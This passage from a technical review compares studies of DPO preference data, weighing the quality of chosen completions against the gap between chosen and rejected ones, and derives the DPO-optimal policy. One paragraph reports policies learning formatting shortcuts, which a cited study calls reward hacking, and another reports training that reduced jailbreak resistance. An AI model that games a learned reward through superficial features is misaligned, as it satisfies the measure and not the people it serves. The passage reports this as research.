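| Same chosen completions, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen completions, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Raising the quality of the chosen completions while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected completions nearly the same added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen completions identical added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other.

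The paper also reports gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points from a wider gap, under a heading that describes chosen quality as held constant, but the average chosen score was higher with the large gap in both comparisons, by 0.58 in the first and 1.44 in the second. Judging by the effect of chosen quality elsewhere in the table, a difference of 1.44 could produce the whole 3.0-point gain. The pairs with identical chosen completions are therefore more reliable evidence.

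A one-point increase in the Skywork score of the chosen completion added between 2.3 and 4.0 points of win rate, while a one-point increase in the gap added between 0.3 and 0.9. A win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.6 points in a single run. Averaging three runs doesn't remove the part of that error that comes from the choice of prompts, so the true effect of the gap could be zero or perhaps twice the estimate in the table. Sampling error is too small to explain the effect of chosen quality.

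These results all come from fairly large average gaps between chosen and rejected completions, the narrowest being 1.34. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO learns little when the two completions are nearly the same.

### One reward model as the measure of quality

The same Skywork model scored the completions, sorted them into tiers and decided which member of each pair was chosen, so "quality" in these experiments means a high score from that model. If its scores tend to agree with the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2, selecting completions by score will raise the win rate whether or not people would prefer those completions. This might be one reason the effect is much larger on AlpacaEval 2 than on tests with fixed answers.

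The labels also agree perfectly with the quality scores by construction. Like Ivison and colleagues' subset study, the experiments vary only the completions, so they can't show whether labels matter more than completions.

Pan and colleagues give two reasons for using a single reward model. First, they needed a common scale for completions from many sources. Second, they tried a language model as judge on a version of UltraFeedback, found 10,000 prompts where it and the reward model ranked the completions differently, and got better policies from the data the reward model selected. This result supports using the reward model, but it is also evidence that labels matter, because changing the judge changed the result.

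The experiments leave open how a developer obtains the best completion. Here, a 27-billion-parameter reward model picked it from a pool. A weaker reward model would have picked worse completions, which would have appeared in the results as lower chosen quality. Some of the credit that Pan and colleagues give to the completions therefore belongs to the reward model that selected them.

### Imitating a stronger model

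Some of the best supporting evidence comes from a comparison with training that uses no preference pairs. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it is better to have a strong model judge completions or write them. Developers of many open models at the time trained them first on completions by GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels by GPT-4, and credited the labels with the improvement.

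Sharma and colleagues used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the feedback condition, they ran SFT on GPT-3.5's completions to 10% of the prompts and DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest. This beat SFT on GPT-3.5's completions alone, by more than 10 points of AlpacaEval win rate for most base models. But SFT on GPT-4's completions to all the prompts did at least as well for every base model. And when GPT-4 supplied the completions for the feedback condition too, its labels added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

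The test should have favoured feedback, since the model that labelled the training pairs also judged the final policies. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because a policy that imitates GPT-4 may score higher with GPT-4 as the judge simply by sounding like it. Claude likewise judged the policies that had learnt from Claude.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that makes the coverage argument without the table assumption. There are 100 possible actions, each with a true reward. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th. One policy is trained to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other is trained by learning a reward function from 500,000 perfectly labelled pairs of the student's actions, then reweighting the student's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\beta=0.1$.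 This second policy improves on the student but stays well below the imitator, because the student rarely picks good actions and so the pairs contain few of them. Lowering $\beta$ would shift the policy further towards actions with high learnt rewards, but it would also exploit errors in those rewards. If the student's samples did include actions above the 80th percentile, learning from labels could overtake imitation.

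One of their other results looks at first like evidence against the importance of completions. They swapped preference data between two base models, so that each trained on pairs containing the other's completions:

| Base model | Pairs with Llama 7B's completions | Pairs with Mistral 7B's completions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Either model scored 2.6 points higher with Mistral's completions, while the choice of base model made a difference of 23.5 points. But the paper's usual recipe pairs a completion from the base model with one from the stronger teacher. If the swap of completions followed that recipe, it mostly changed the rejected ones, and Pan and colleagues would expect a small effect.

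The advice to imitate depends on having a stronger model to copy. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending it to human feedback, where RLHF has a good record of improving on SFT. People asked to write thousands of detailed answers may write mediocre ones but still recognise a good answer when they read it. People also find judging easier than writing, but a language model has to read two long completions to compare them, which can take more compute than writing one.

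### Filtering out poor chosen completions

If the quality of chosen completions limits how well DPO works, removing pairs where that quality is low should help, even though it leaves less data. Morimura and colleagues tested this on small models. They first had a policy with 160 million parameters write completions for AlpacaFarm prompts, and used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In the high-quality dataset, the chosen completion was the best of 16 samples and the rejected one was picked at random from the other 15. In the low-quality dataset, the policy wrote only two completions per prompt. A mixed dataset took half its prompts from each.

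Over five runs, DPO did worse on the mixed dataset than on the high-quality one, while PPO did about equally well on both. That fits the difference between the algorithms, since only DPO trains the policy directly on the dataset completions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the chosen completions, because the mixed dataset had both a lower average chosen score (by 0.6) and a smaller gap between chosen and rejected scores (1.4 instead of 1.8).

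Before each pass through the data, filtered DPO has the policy write a new completion to every prompt, and a reward model trained on the same preference pairs compares it with the chosen one. If the new completion scores higher, the filter drops the pair for good, so the standard rises as the policy improves. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on the mixed data matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality data.

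They then tried a more realistic mixture from HH-RLHF, with a quarter of the completions from the original dataset and the rest from their own SFT model. On the helpfulness prompts, filtering raised the win rate against the SFT model from 54.3% to 62.8%, with GPT-4o as judge. On the harmlessness prompts, it rose from 89.1% to 94.4%. Human annotators also preferred the filtered policy's completions, in 66% of 100 judgements on helpfulness and 60% of 100 on harmlessness.

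Poor chosen completions may therefore make the policy worse. Morimura and colleagues reason that probabilities sum to one, so making a poor completion more likely takes probability away from good ones. Wrongly rejecting a good completion does less harm, because the policy usually has many other good ones available. But the filter also changed how long the policy trained and on how many pairs, and it probably removed many pairs with a narrow gap between the two completions. Dropping the same number of pairs at random would show how much of the gain came from the completions. The largest policy in their study had 2.8 billion parameters, and the weak-only pairs in Ivison and colleagues' study still improved a much larger one.

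### Tracing poor completions back to the prompt

A prompt such as "Summarise the text below" with no text below it can't have a good completion. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, argue that prompts like this limit completion quality before anyone samples or labels anything. They graded 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts for quality and had Llama 3 8B write several completions for each. Better prompts led to higher reward scores for both the best and worst completions.

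They address this by rewriting prompts. The policy writes two completions, and if the lower of their reward scores falls below a threshold, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and rewrites it. The policy then answers the new version, and the process repeats up to three times. This costs about $0.0026 per sample. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

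| Data for DPO on Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.5 |
| Original prompts | 11.9 |
| Weak prompts filtered out | 9.0 |
| Weak prompts rewritten | 18.8 |

Filtering hurt Lee and colleagues' results, though it had helped Morimura and colleagues. Lee and colleagues filtered the data once, before training, while Morimura and colleagues compared each chosen completion with what the policy could write at that point in training. Losing the prompts that were filtered out may also have mattered more here.

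The gain from rewriting is harder to attribute to the quality of the chosen completions alone, because rewriting also improves the rejected completions and changes what the policy trains on. The gain also depends on which reward model labels the pairs. For the results in the table, the reward model ArmoRM both selected the weak prompts and labelled the pairs. When a different reward model supplied the labels, rewriting raised the win rate from 11.7% to 13.9%, a gain of 2.2 points instead of 6.9.

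## The view that the gap between the two completions matters most

Geng, Ivison and colleagues argued in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (July 2025) that a policy can learn from pairs in which both completions are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. They call this difference in quality the delta. If they are right, a developer can pair a small model's completions with those of an even smaller one, without using strong models or paid judges.

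The hypothesis is that, for a given policy, preference training on some pairs lifts the policy above the quality of the chosen completion, even though that completion is no better than what the policy can already write. SFT on the chosen completion therefore does no good or does harm. The hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist, so a pair whose gap doesn't help wouldn't refute it.

### Three headings preferred to two

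Geng and colleagues first used the number of bold headings in a completion, which a program can count, as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, wrote 5.9 headings on average when asked to include some. The researchers had the model write completions with exact numbers of headings, then trained it on 16,384 examples at a time.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings afterwards |
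|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate completions with three headings made it write fewer headings. Training it to prefer completions with three headings over completions with two made it write 81, although no completion in the training data had more than three. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the increase must come from the direction of the gap between the two completions.

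The trained model put nearly every word in bold. A pair with three headings and two shows the policy which way to go, but gives it no indication of where to stop. Geng and colleagues defined more headings as better, so 81 counts as a success here. Someone who wanted slightly more structure would call it overoptimisation. (SFT on nine headings also overshot, so some of the excess may come from how easily a model picks up this feature.)

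### Gaps in general quality

Headings are only one simple feature, so Geng and colleagues also tested general quality. They removed from UltraFeedback all completions by models that Chatbot Arena users rated similarly to or higher than Llama 3.2 3B. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.2 3B's average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the chosen completions lowered it to 54.0. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5 and SFT lowered it to 56.1.

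A stricter test trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs in which its own completions were chosen and Llama 3.2 3B's were rejected, so it never saw a completion better than it could already write. Its average across eight benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, and fell by 0.7 when the pairs were reversed. The gain alone could be chance, especially as Geng and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on GSM8K, one of the eight. The 1.1-point difference between the two orderings is better evidence because both runs used the same texts.

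### Matching a recipe built on strong models

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. Tülu's developers had built a preference dataset for it from 271,000 prompts, with completions from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every chosen completion and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one. They also tried two other pairs of small models.

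| Data for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best weak pairs matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen completions 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, a practice they took from the Tülu 3 team. The recipe also matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo 2 7B, averaging 55.0 against 54.8. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, reached 62.4 on the Qwen 3B pairs.

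However, Qwen 3B was stronger than the starting policy on seven of the 11 benchmarks, although their averages were about the same. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and the policy scored 31.2. Training raised the policy's scores by an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks, compared with 2.6 on the four where Qwen 3B was weaker. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from chosen completions that were better than the policy's own in the areas that improved.

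That can't be the whole explanation, because the trained policy ended far above Qwen 3B on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1 against 17.8) and well above it on GSM8K (83.4 against 77.7). The pairs from Qwen 1.5B are a cleaner test, because that model beat the starting policy only on MATH. Training on them still raised the other ten benchmarks by about 1.4 points on average. This supports the hypothesis, but the effect is much smaller than the headline gain of 6.2 points.

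A pair of models can also differ in ways the developer doesn't want the policy to learn. Training on the Qwen 3B pairs lowered the average on six safety benchmarks from 93.2 to 85.5, and training on the original data lowered it to 87.3. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Qwen 3B, which wrote the preferred completions, is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1 on resistance. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy learned from this difference too.

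### How wide the gap should be

To test how much the size of the gap matters, Geng and colleagues made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always wrote the chosen completion. GPT-4o rated 10,000 completions from each model on a five-point scale, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average ratings.

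The trained policy's performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, which suggests that weak pairs could match it because both datasets had gaps already too wide for further widening to help. The threshold is a difference between averages on GPT-4o's scale, so it gives little indication of how large the gap in an individual pair should be.

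The quality of the chosen completions still mattered. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B's completions as chosen helped less than their gap would predict, probably because that model is much weaker than the policy. But once the chosen completions came from a model about as good as the policy, stronger ones added little. Geng and colleagues based this on the best dataset for each chosen model. They had only one dataset to pick from for the 1.5B model but six for the 72B model, so the comparison favoured large models, yet the gains still levelled off. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the completions came from a model stronger than the policy, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even with the 72B model's completions, SFT gained less than DPO did with the 3B model's completions as chosen.

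Of the 21 datasets, two made the policy worse: the one that paired the 72B model with the 32B model and the one that paired it with the 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected completions fell during training on these datasets. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both completions are much better than the policy's own, because the policy learns to avoid good text.

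The developers of Olmo 3, a later open model, tried to improve an older preference dataset by upgrading the models that wrote its completions, but got no gain (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They think the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected completions no longer differed enough. Once they built pairs with more contrast, GPT-judged data clearly beat the old dataset. GPT-judged pairs and pairs labelled by model size improved different tasks, so the developers combined the two.

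### When the rejected completion is the worst of hundreds

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a case where a wide gap does harm, whereas the Qwen experiment suggests that it does none. They had four Llama 3 and Mistral models each write 200 completions per prompt, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt they picked seven completions: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions, and trained each model on its own completions.

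They repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 completions per prompt. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results when the highest-scoring completion was used as the chosen one. The model scored 23.8 before training.

| Rejected completion | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |
| One above | 42.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One below | 48.3 |
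| Two below | 49.1 |
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0 |

Narrow gaps did badly, as Geng and colleagues would predict, and so did the widest one. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected completion should score two standard deviations below the mean. The evidence for that exact point is thin, because moving from the mean to two deviations below it added only 0.9 points, less than the sampling error of about 1.7. Their practical rule is to reject the lowest-scoring of five random completions, which would average only 1.2 deviations below the mean if scores were normally distributed. The results fit a wide range of similarly effective gaps better than a single best one.

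The 7-point fall at the bottom is harder to dismiss, and it matters in practice because pairing the best sample with the worst is a common way to build DPO data. With that method, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 45.2 with five samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20 and 43.0 with 60. When Xiao and colleagues instead took the rejected completion from only five samples and the chosen one from a growing pool, performance mostly kept improving up to 200 samples.

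Xiao and colleagues suggest that the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring completions grows with the number of samples until the DPO loss saturates. But the DPO loss doesn't include the reward model's scores, and the size of the gap may not be the cause. If the scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 400 would be about three standard deviations below the mean, only one lower than the rejected completions that worked best. A more likely cause is that the lowest-scoring of 400 completions may be garbled or off topic. The policy can learn to avoid such text without learning what separates a good answer from a mediocre one. Consistent with this, the pairs of extremes had the lowest training loss of the six datasets for which it was recorded.

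### Labelling by model size

The weak-pair recipe labels the larger model's completion as the better one, which is sometimes wrong for an individual pair. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, it agreed with these labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

The averages were similar, but scores on individual tests differed. GPT-4o's labels raised the TruthfulQA score to 62.4, compared with 57.7 under the size rule, but did worse on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote completions about 200 characters longer on that test, and Geng and colleagues think the length correction penalised it for this.

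So changing nearly one label in five had little effect on the average, but model size is itself a fairly accurate source of labels. Labels still matter, since reversing them turned a gain into a loss in the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B's own completions. The pairs on which the size rule and GPT-4o disagree may also be the close ones, where a wrong label probably does little harm.

### A theorem about two weak teachers

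Geng and colleagues also prove that a gap between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student when the models are logistic regressions, which are much simpler than language models. A logistic regression classifies an input as 0 or 1 depending on which side of a plane it falls. Each model is defined by a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. The two teachers label random inputs, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels.

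When the teachers agree on an input, the two halves of the update cancel, so the student learns only from inputs where they disagree. On average, those updates move the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Because the better teacher is closer to the ideal, this difference points partly towards the ideal, however poor both teachers are.

The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which could make the student worse. Training helps if

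$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,s$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the ideal direction. The left side is the gap between the teachers multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The quantity $s$ on the right measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so $s$ is usually close to zero. In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs meet the condition.

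The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it can be tiny. If all the errors in that example are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training also has to stop early, because otherwise the student's direction approaches the difference between the teachers, which classifies only about 57% of inputs correctly. This is another form of the runaway in the heading experiment, although DPO's loss, unlike the theorem's simpler one, pushes less on pairs that the policy has already separated.

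The theorem also assumes that the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's, but language models trained on much the same internet text probably share many misconceptions. Training on a preference between two completions changes style, length and content together, and a binary label has nothing equivalent. The theorem makes it plausible that weak pairs can help, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

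### Weak pairs for mathematical reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the experiments to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B, an Nvidia model, on 16,500 maths problems. For the weak pairs, a 7-billion-parameter s1 model wrote the chosen solutions and a 3-billion-parameter s1 model wrote the rejected solutions. For the strong pairs, the much more capable DeepSeek-R1 wrote both, and a program checked which answers were correct. Training on the weak pairs improved Nemotron-8B's maths about as much as training on the strong pairs, but SFT on the weak chosen solutions made it worse.

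Lee and colleagues then kept the 3B model as the source of rejected solutions and used steadily stronger models for the chosen ones. Maths scores barely changed, but scores on science and coding tests rose. They attribute the rise to the wider gap, but the chosen solutions themselves also improved, so the result is also consistent with Pan and colleagues' view.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the gap hypothesis. They took correct and incorrect solutions by a single model, Nemotron-4B, and trained the policy on all four combinations. Every combination, even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones, raised the maths score from the base model's 71.1% or so to between 71.9% and 73.0%. They infer that the policy learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. But nothing in this design makes the reasoning better in an incorrect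 solution than in a correct one, so it isn't clear which gap the policy could have learned from. Training on the same pairs with random labels would show whether DPO on these texts helps regardless of which one is chosen.

### Shortcuts in pairs from two models

The most direct challenge to the weak-pair recipe is *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026). Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues started with the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the completions and a language model judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced the completions with new ones from a larger and a smaller model in the same family, and labelled the larger model's completion as the preferred one. They repeated this with several pairs of models.

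| Data for DPO on OLMo 2 1B | IFEval | GSM8K | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 61.6 | 51.9 | 38.8 |
| Original, many models and a judge | +7.8 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| Two models, labelled by size (average over pairs) | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Six other policies with up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. All six improved when trained on the original data, but three got worse when trained on completions from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

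Curci and colleagues blame shortcuts, such as a rule based only on bullet points. If the larger model's completion is always the chosen one, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its completions and the smaller in 40%, this rule will identify the chosen completion 70% of the time. Its accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two rates, and more data from the same two models doesn't reduce it. When many models write the completions and a judge chooses between them, the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes the rejected one, so the shortcut becomes less reliable.

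The two-model pairs contain shortcuts. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer completion in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. For another pair of models, whose completions differed little in length, a classifier given only formatting could separate chosen from rejected completions to GSM8K prompts fairly well. Policies also learned to tell the two completions apart much more accurately on two-model data than on the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, but the two-model pairs would also be easier to tell apart if the true quality gap between their completions were wider.

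The shortcuts may help explain the conflict with Geng and colleagues' results. Their best pairs had slightly longer rejected completions on average, so length gave the policy little help. But length alone can't explain the conflict, because Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and still did badly. The two studies also used different generators, and the later one used mostly smaller policies, either of which could matter.

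To test their explanation, Curci and colleagues drew completions from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. With nine models instead of two, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B. It rose less for Qwen1.5 4B and not at all for Mistral 7B. All four still gained much less than they did from the original dataset, so using more models recovers only part of the combined benefit of the original completions and the judge's labels.

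## Why the experiments on completions disagree

Ivison and colleagues found that stronger source models made little difference, Pan and colleagues found that better chosen completions made a large difference, and Geng and colleagues matched the results of a strong dataset using pairs of weak completions. All three groups ran DPO on models from the Tülu family, but they varied different things and measured quality on different scales.

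| | Ivison and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | TÜLU 2 13B | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Tülu-3-8B-SFT |
| Source of completions | 17 models, GPT-4 to Falcon-40B | Two public datasets and Mistral models | Pairs of small or large Qwen and Llama models |
| Strength relative to the starting model | Probably from well above to well below | Best tier well above, other tiers unknown | From well below to well above |
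| What varied | Group of source models | Reward scores of chosen and rejected completions | Which two models wrote the pair |
| Labeller | GPT-4 | Skywork reward model | Rule that the larger model wins |
| Gap | Uncontrolled | 1.3 to 7.6 reward points on UltraFeedback | Either side of 0.55 on a five-point scale |
| Number of pairs | 10,000 | 41,633 on UltraFeedback | About 265,000 in the main runs |
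| Algorithm | DPO | DPO | DPO |
| Evaluation | Average over 11 benchmarks | Five benchmarks, mainly AlpacaEval 2 | Average over 11 benchmarks |

The entry for Pan and colleagues' best tier is inferred from their SFT run, in which imitating those completions nearly tripled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

### Which conclusions conflict

Neither of the two later studies tested the claim that labels matter more than completions, so they do not refute it. The flat result from Ivison and colleagues is also compatible with the effect that Pan and colleagues found, since small subsets and narrow gaps could have hidden that effect. The strong models' average ratings span 0.38 points and the middle models' span 0.32, both below the 0.55 at which gains levelled off for Geng and colleagues. This comparison is rough, because the judges differed and the gap within a pair can exceed the gap between two models'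 averages. It also does not explain why the middle group did best.

Pan et al. and Geng et al. largely agree about the gap between the two completions. Both found that the completions have to differ, but that widening an already clear difference adds little.

The experiments disagree about how the quality of the chosen completions affects the policy. Pan and colleagues describe that quality as a ceiling on what the policy can reach, and call it unreasonable to expect much better. Geng and colleagues reported policies that ended well above the models that wrote their chosen completions. They also found that once the chosen completions match the policy's own level, better ones hardly help, whereas Pan and colleagues saw gains up to their best tier of completions. A theorem in Pan and colleagues' paper can settle the dispute about the ceiling.

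### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

Theorem 4.3 in Pan and colleagues' paper describes the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. For a single prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that the chosen completion is $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that the rejected completion is $y$. The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected completions are independent.

Pan and colleagues prove it with a functional derivative, but there is a shorter route. Take any two completions, $a$ and $b$. The data contains the pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy's predicted preference equals the share that $a$ wins. With $\hat r(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ as before, that means

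$$\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Undoing the sigmoid gives

$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Setting $\hat r(y)$ to $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant satisfies this for every pair at once. Solving for the policy then gives the theorem:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

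The optimal policy generates more of whatever appears more often in the chosen completions than in the rejected ones, and its formula has no term for absolute quality.

Suppose every completion is either good or bad. The reference policy produces a good one 60% of the time, and good completions make up 50% of the chosen set and 30% of the rejected set. At $\beta=1$, the good completions get a weight of $0.6\times0.5/0.3=1.00$ and the bad ones get $0.4\times0.5/0.7=0.29$. Dividing the good completions' weight by the total shows that the policy at the optimum produces good completions 78% of the time.

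The chosen set in this example is worse than what the reference policy already writes. SFT on it would lower the policy from 60% towards 50%, while DPO's optimum is above 60%. This illustrates the delta learning hypothesis. The table shows results for different versions of the two sets, and adds the optimum at $\beta=0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used in training.

| Good in reference | Good in chosen set | Good in rejected set | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
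|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 99% |

Pan and colleagues' theorem doesn't make the chosen completions a ceiling. They support the idea of a ceiling with a special case, in which $\beta=1$ and the rejected completions come from the reference policy. The optimum then equals the chosen distribution, as in the last two rows. At $\beta=0.1$ the two are no longer equal, and a chosen set with 70% good completions leads to a policy that produces 99% good completions.

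If completions are either good or bad, the optimum is better than the reference policy whenever good completions are more common in the chosen set than in the rejected set. At $\beta=1$, it is also better than the chosen set whenever the rejected set is worse than the reference policy. Smaller values of $\beta$ magnify any difference.

The formula also shows how training can fail:

- If the two sets have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy stays at the reference.
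- If excellent completions are equally common in both sets, merely good ones can crowd them out. Suppose the reference policy writes 10% excellent, 50% good and 40% bad completions, the chosen set has the same mix, and the rejected set has 10%, 30% and 60%. At $\beta=1$, the share of excellent completions falls to 8%. At $\beta=0.1$ it falls to about 0.1%.
- If a superficial feature separates the sets, the policy learns it. With bullet points in 80% of chosen and 40% of rejected completions, a reference policy that uses them half the time would move to 86% at $\beta=1$.

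The crowding-out case may help explain why the two Qwen datasets made the policy worse. Both paired the 72-billion-parameter model with another large one, so both models probably produced excellent text often. The bullet-point case is the kind of shortcut that Curci and colleagues blame for the failure of many two-model datasets.

### Why worse rejected completions may add little

In the two-type example, chosen and rejected completions matter equally, because doubling the odds of a good completion in the chosen set has the same effect as halving them in the rejected set. The asymmetry that Pan and colleagues observed must therefore come from something the example leaves out.

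Pan and colleagues' explanation is that two rejected sets can differ only in kinds of text that the chosen set almost never contains. If a developer replaces dull rejected completions with garbled ones, and the chosen set contains neither, the ratio for the good text stays the same and so does the optimum. They cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who paired the best of several samples with either the worst or a random one and got similar results. The same reasoning would explain the plateau that Geng and colleagues found as they widened the gap.

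The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected completions are independent, so its predictions can be off when a judge compares the two. Suppose 40% of completions are good and a perfect judge picks the better one in each pair. Then 64% of chosen completions and 16% of rejected ones are good, and the formula predicts a policy that writes good completions 93% of the time at $\beta=1$. But the judge never prefers a bad completion to a good one, so the loss keeps falling as the policy's share of good completions approaches 100%. The size-labelled pairs of Geng and colleagues come closer to meeting the assumption than Pan and colleagues' own data, because two models answer separately and nobody compares their answers before labelling them.

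Real training also stops far short of the optimum. Pan and colleagues made only two passes through the data at a low learning rate, and none of the trained policies came near the extreme values in the right-hand column of the table.

Pan and colleagues point out that RLHF would reach the same optimum as DPO if its reward were $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. In the 50% and 30% example, that reward is 0.51 for a good completion and −0.34 for a bad one. The mix of chosen and rejected completions in DPO therefore acts as a reward model, which makes it hard to attribute a result to completions or rewards alone.

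### Completions that the policy wrote itself

The studies also differ in how closely their completions resembled the policy's own. This could matter even when the completions are equally good, because pairs made from the policy's own samples target mistakes it actually makes. If the policy makes a certain kind of mistake in only 0.1% of its completions, training it to avoid that mistake can improve at most 0.1% of them.

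Three papers from 2024 made related arguments, which Ivison and colleagues summarise:

- Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, single out two ingredients: sampling from the policy, and pushing down the probability of poor completions. Both matter when the best completions are far from what the base model tends to write and the preference data is skewed.
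- Tang, Guo and colleagues, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compare a fixed dataset with several ways of updating or reordering the data during training. They used IPO, a variant of DPO.
- Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, report that DPO does poorly on data unlike the initial model's own text. PPO and a partly online form of DPO did better.

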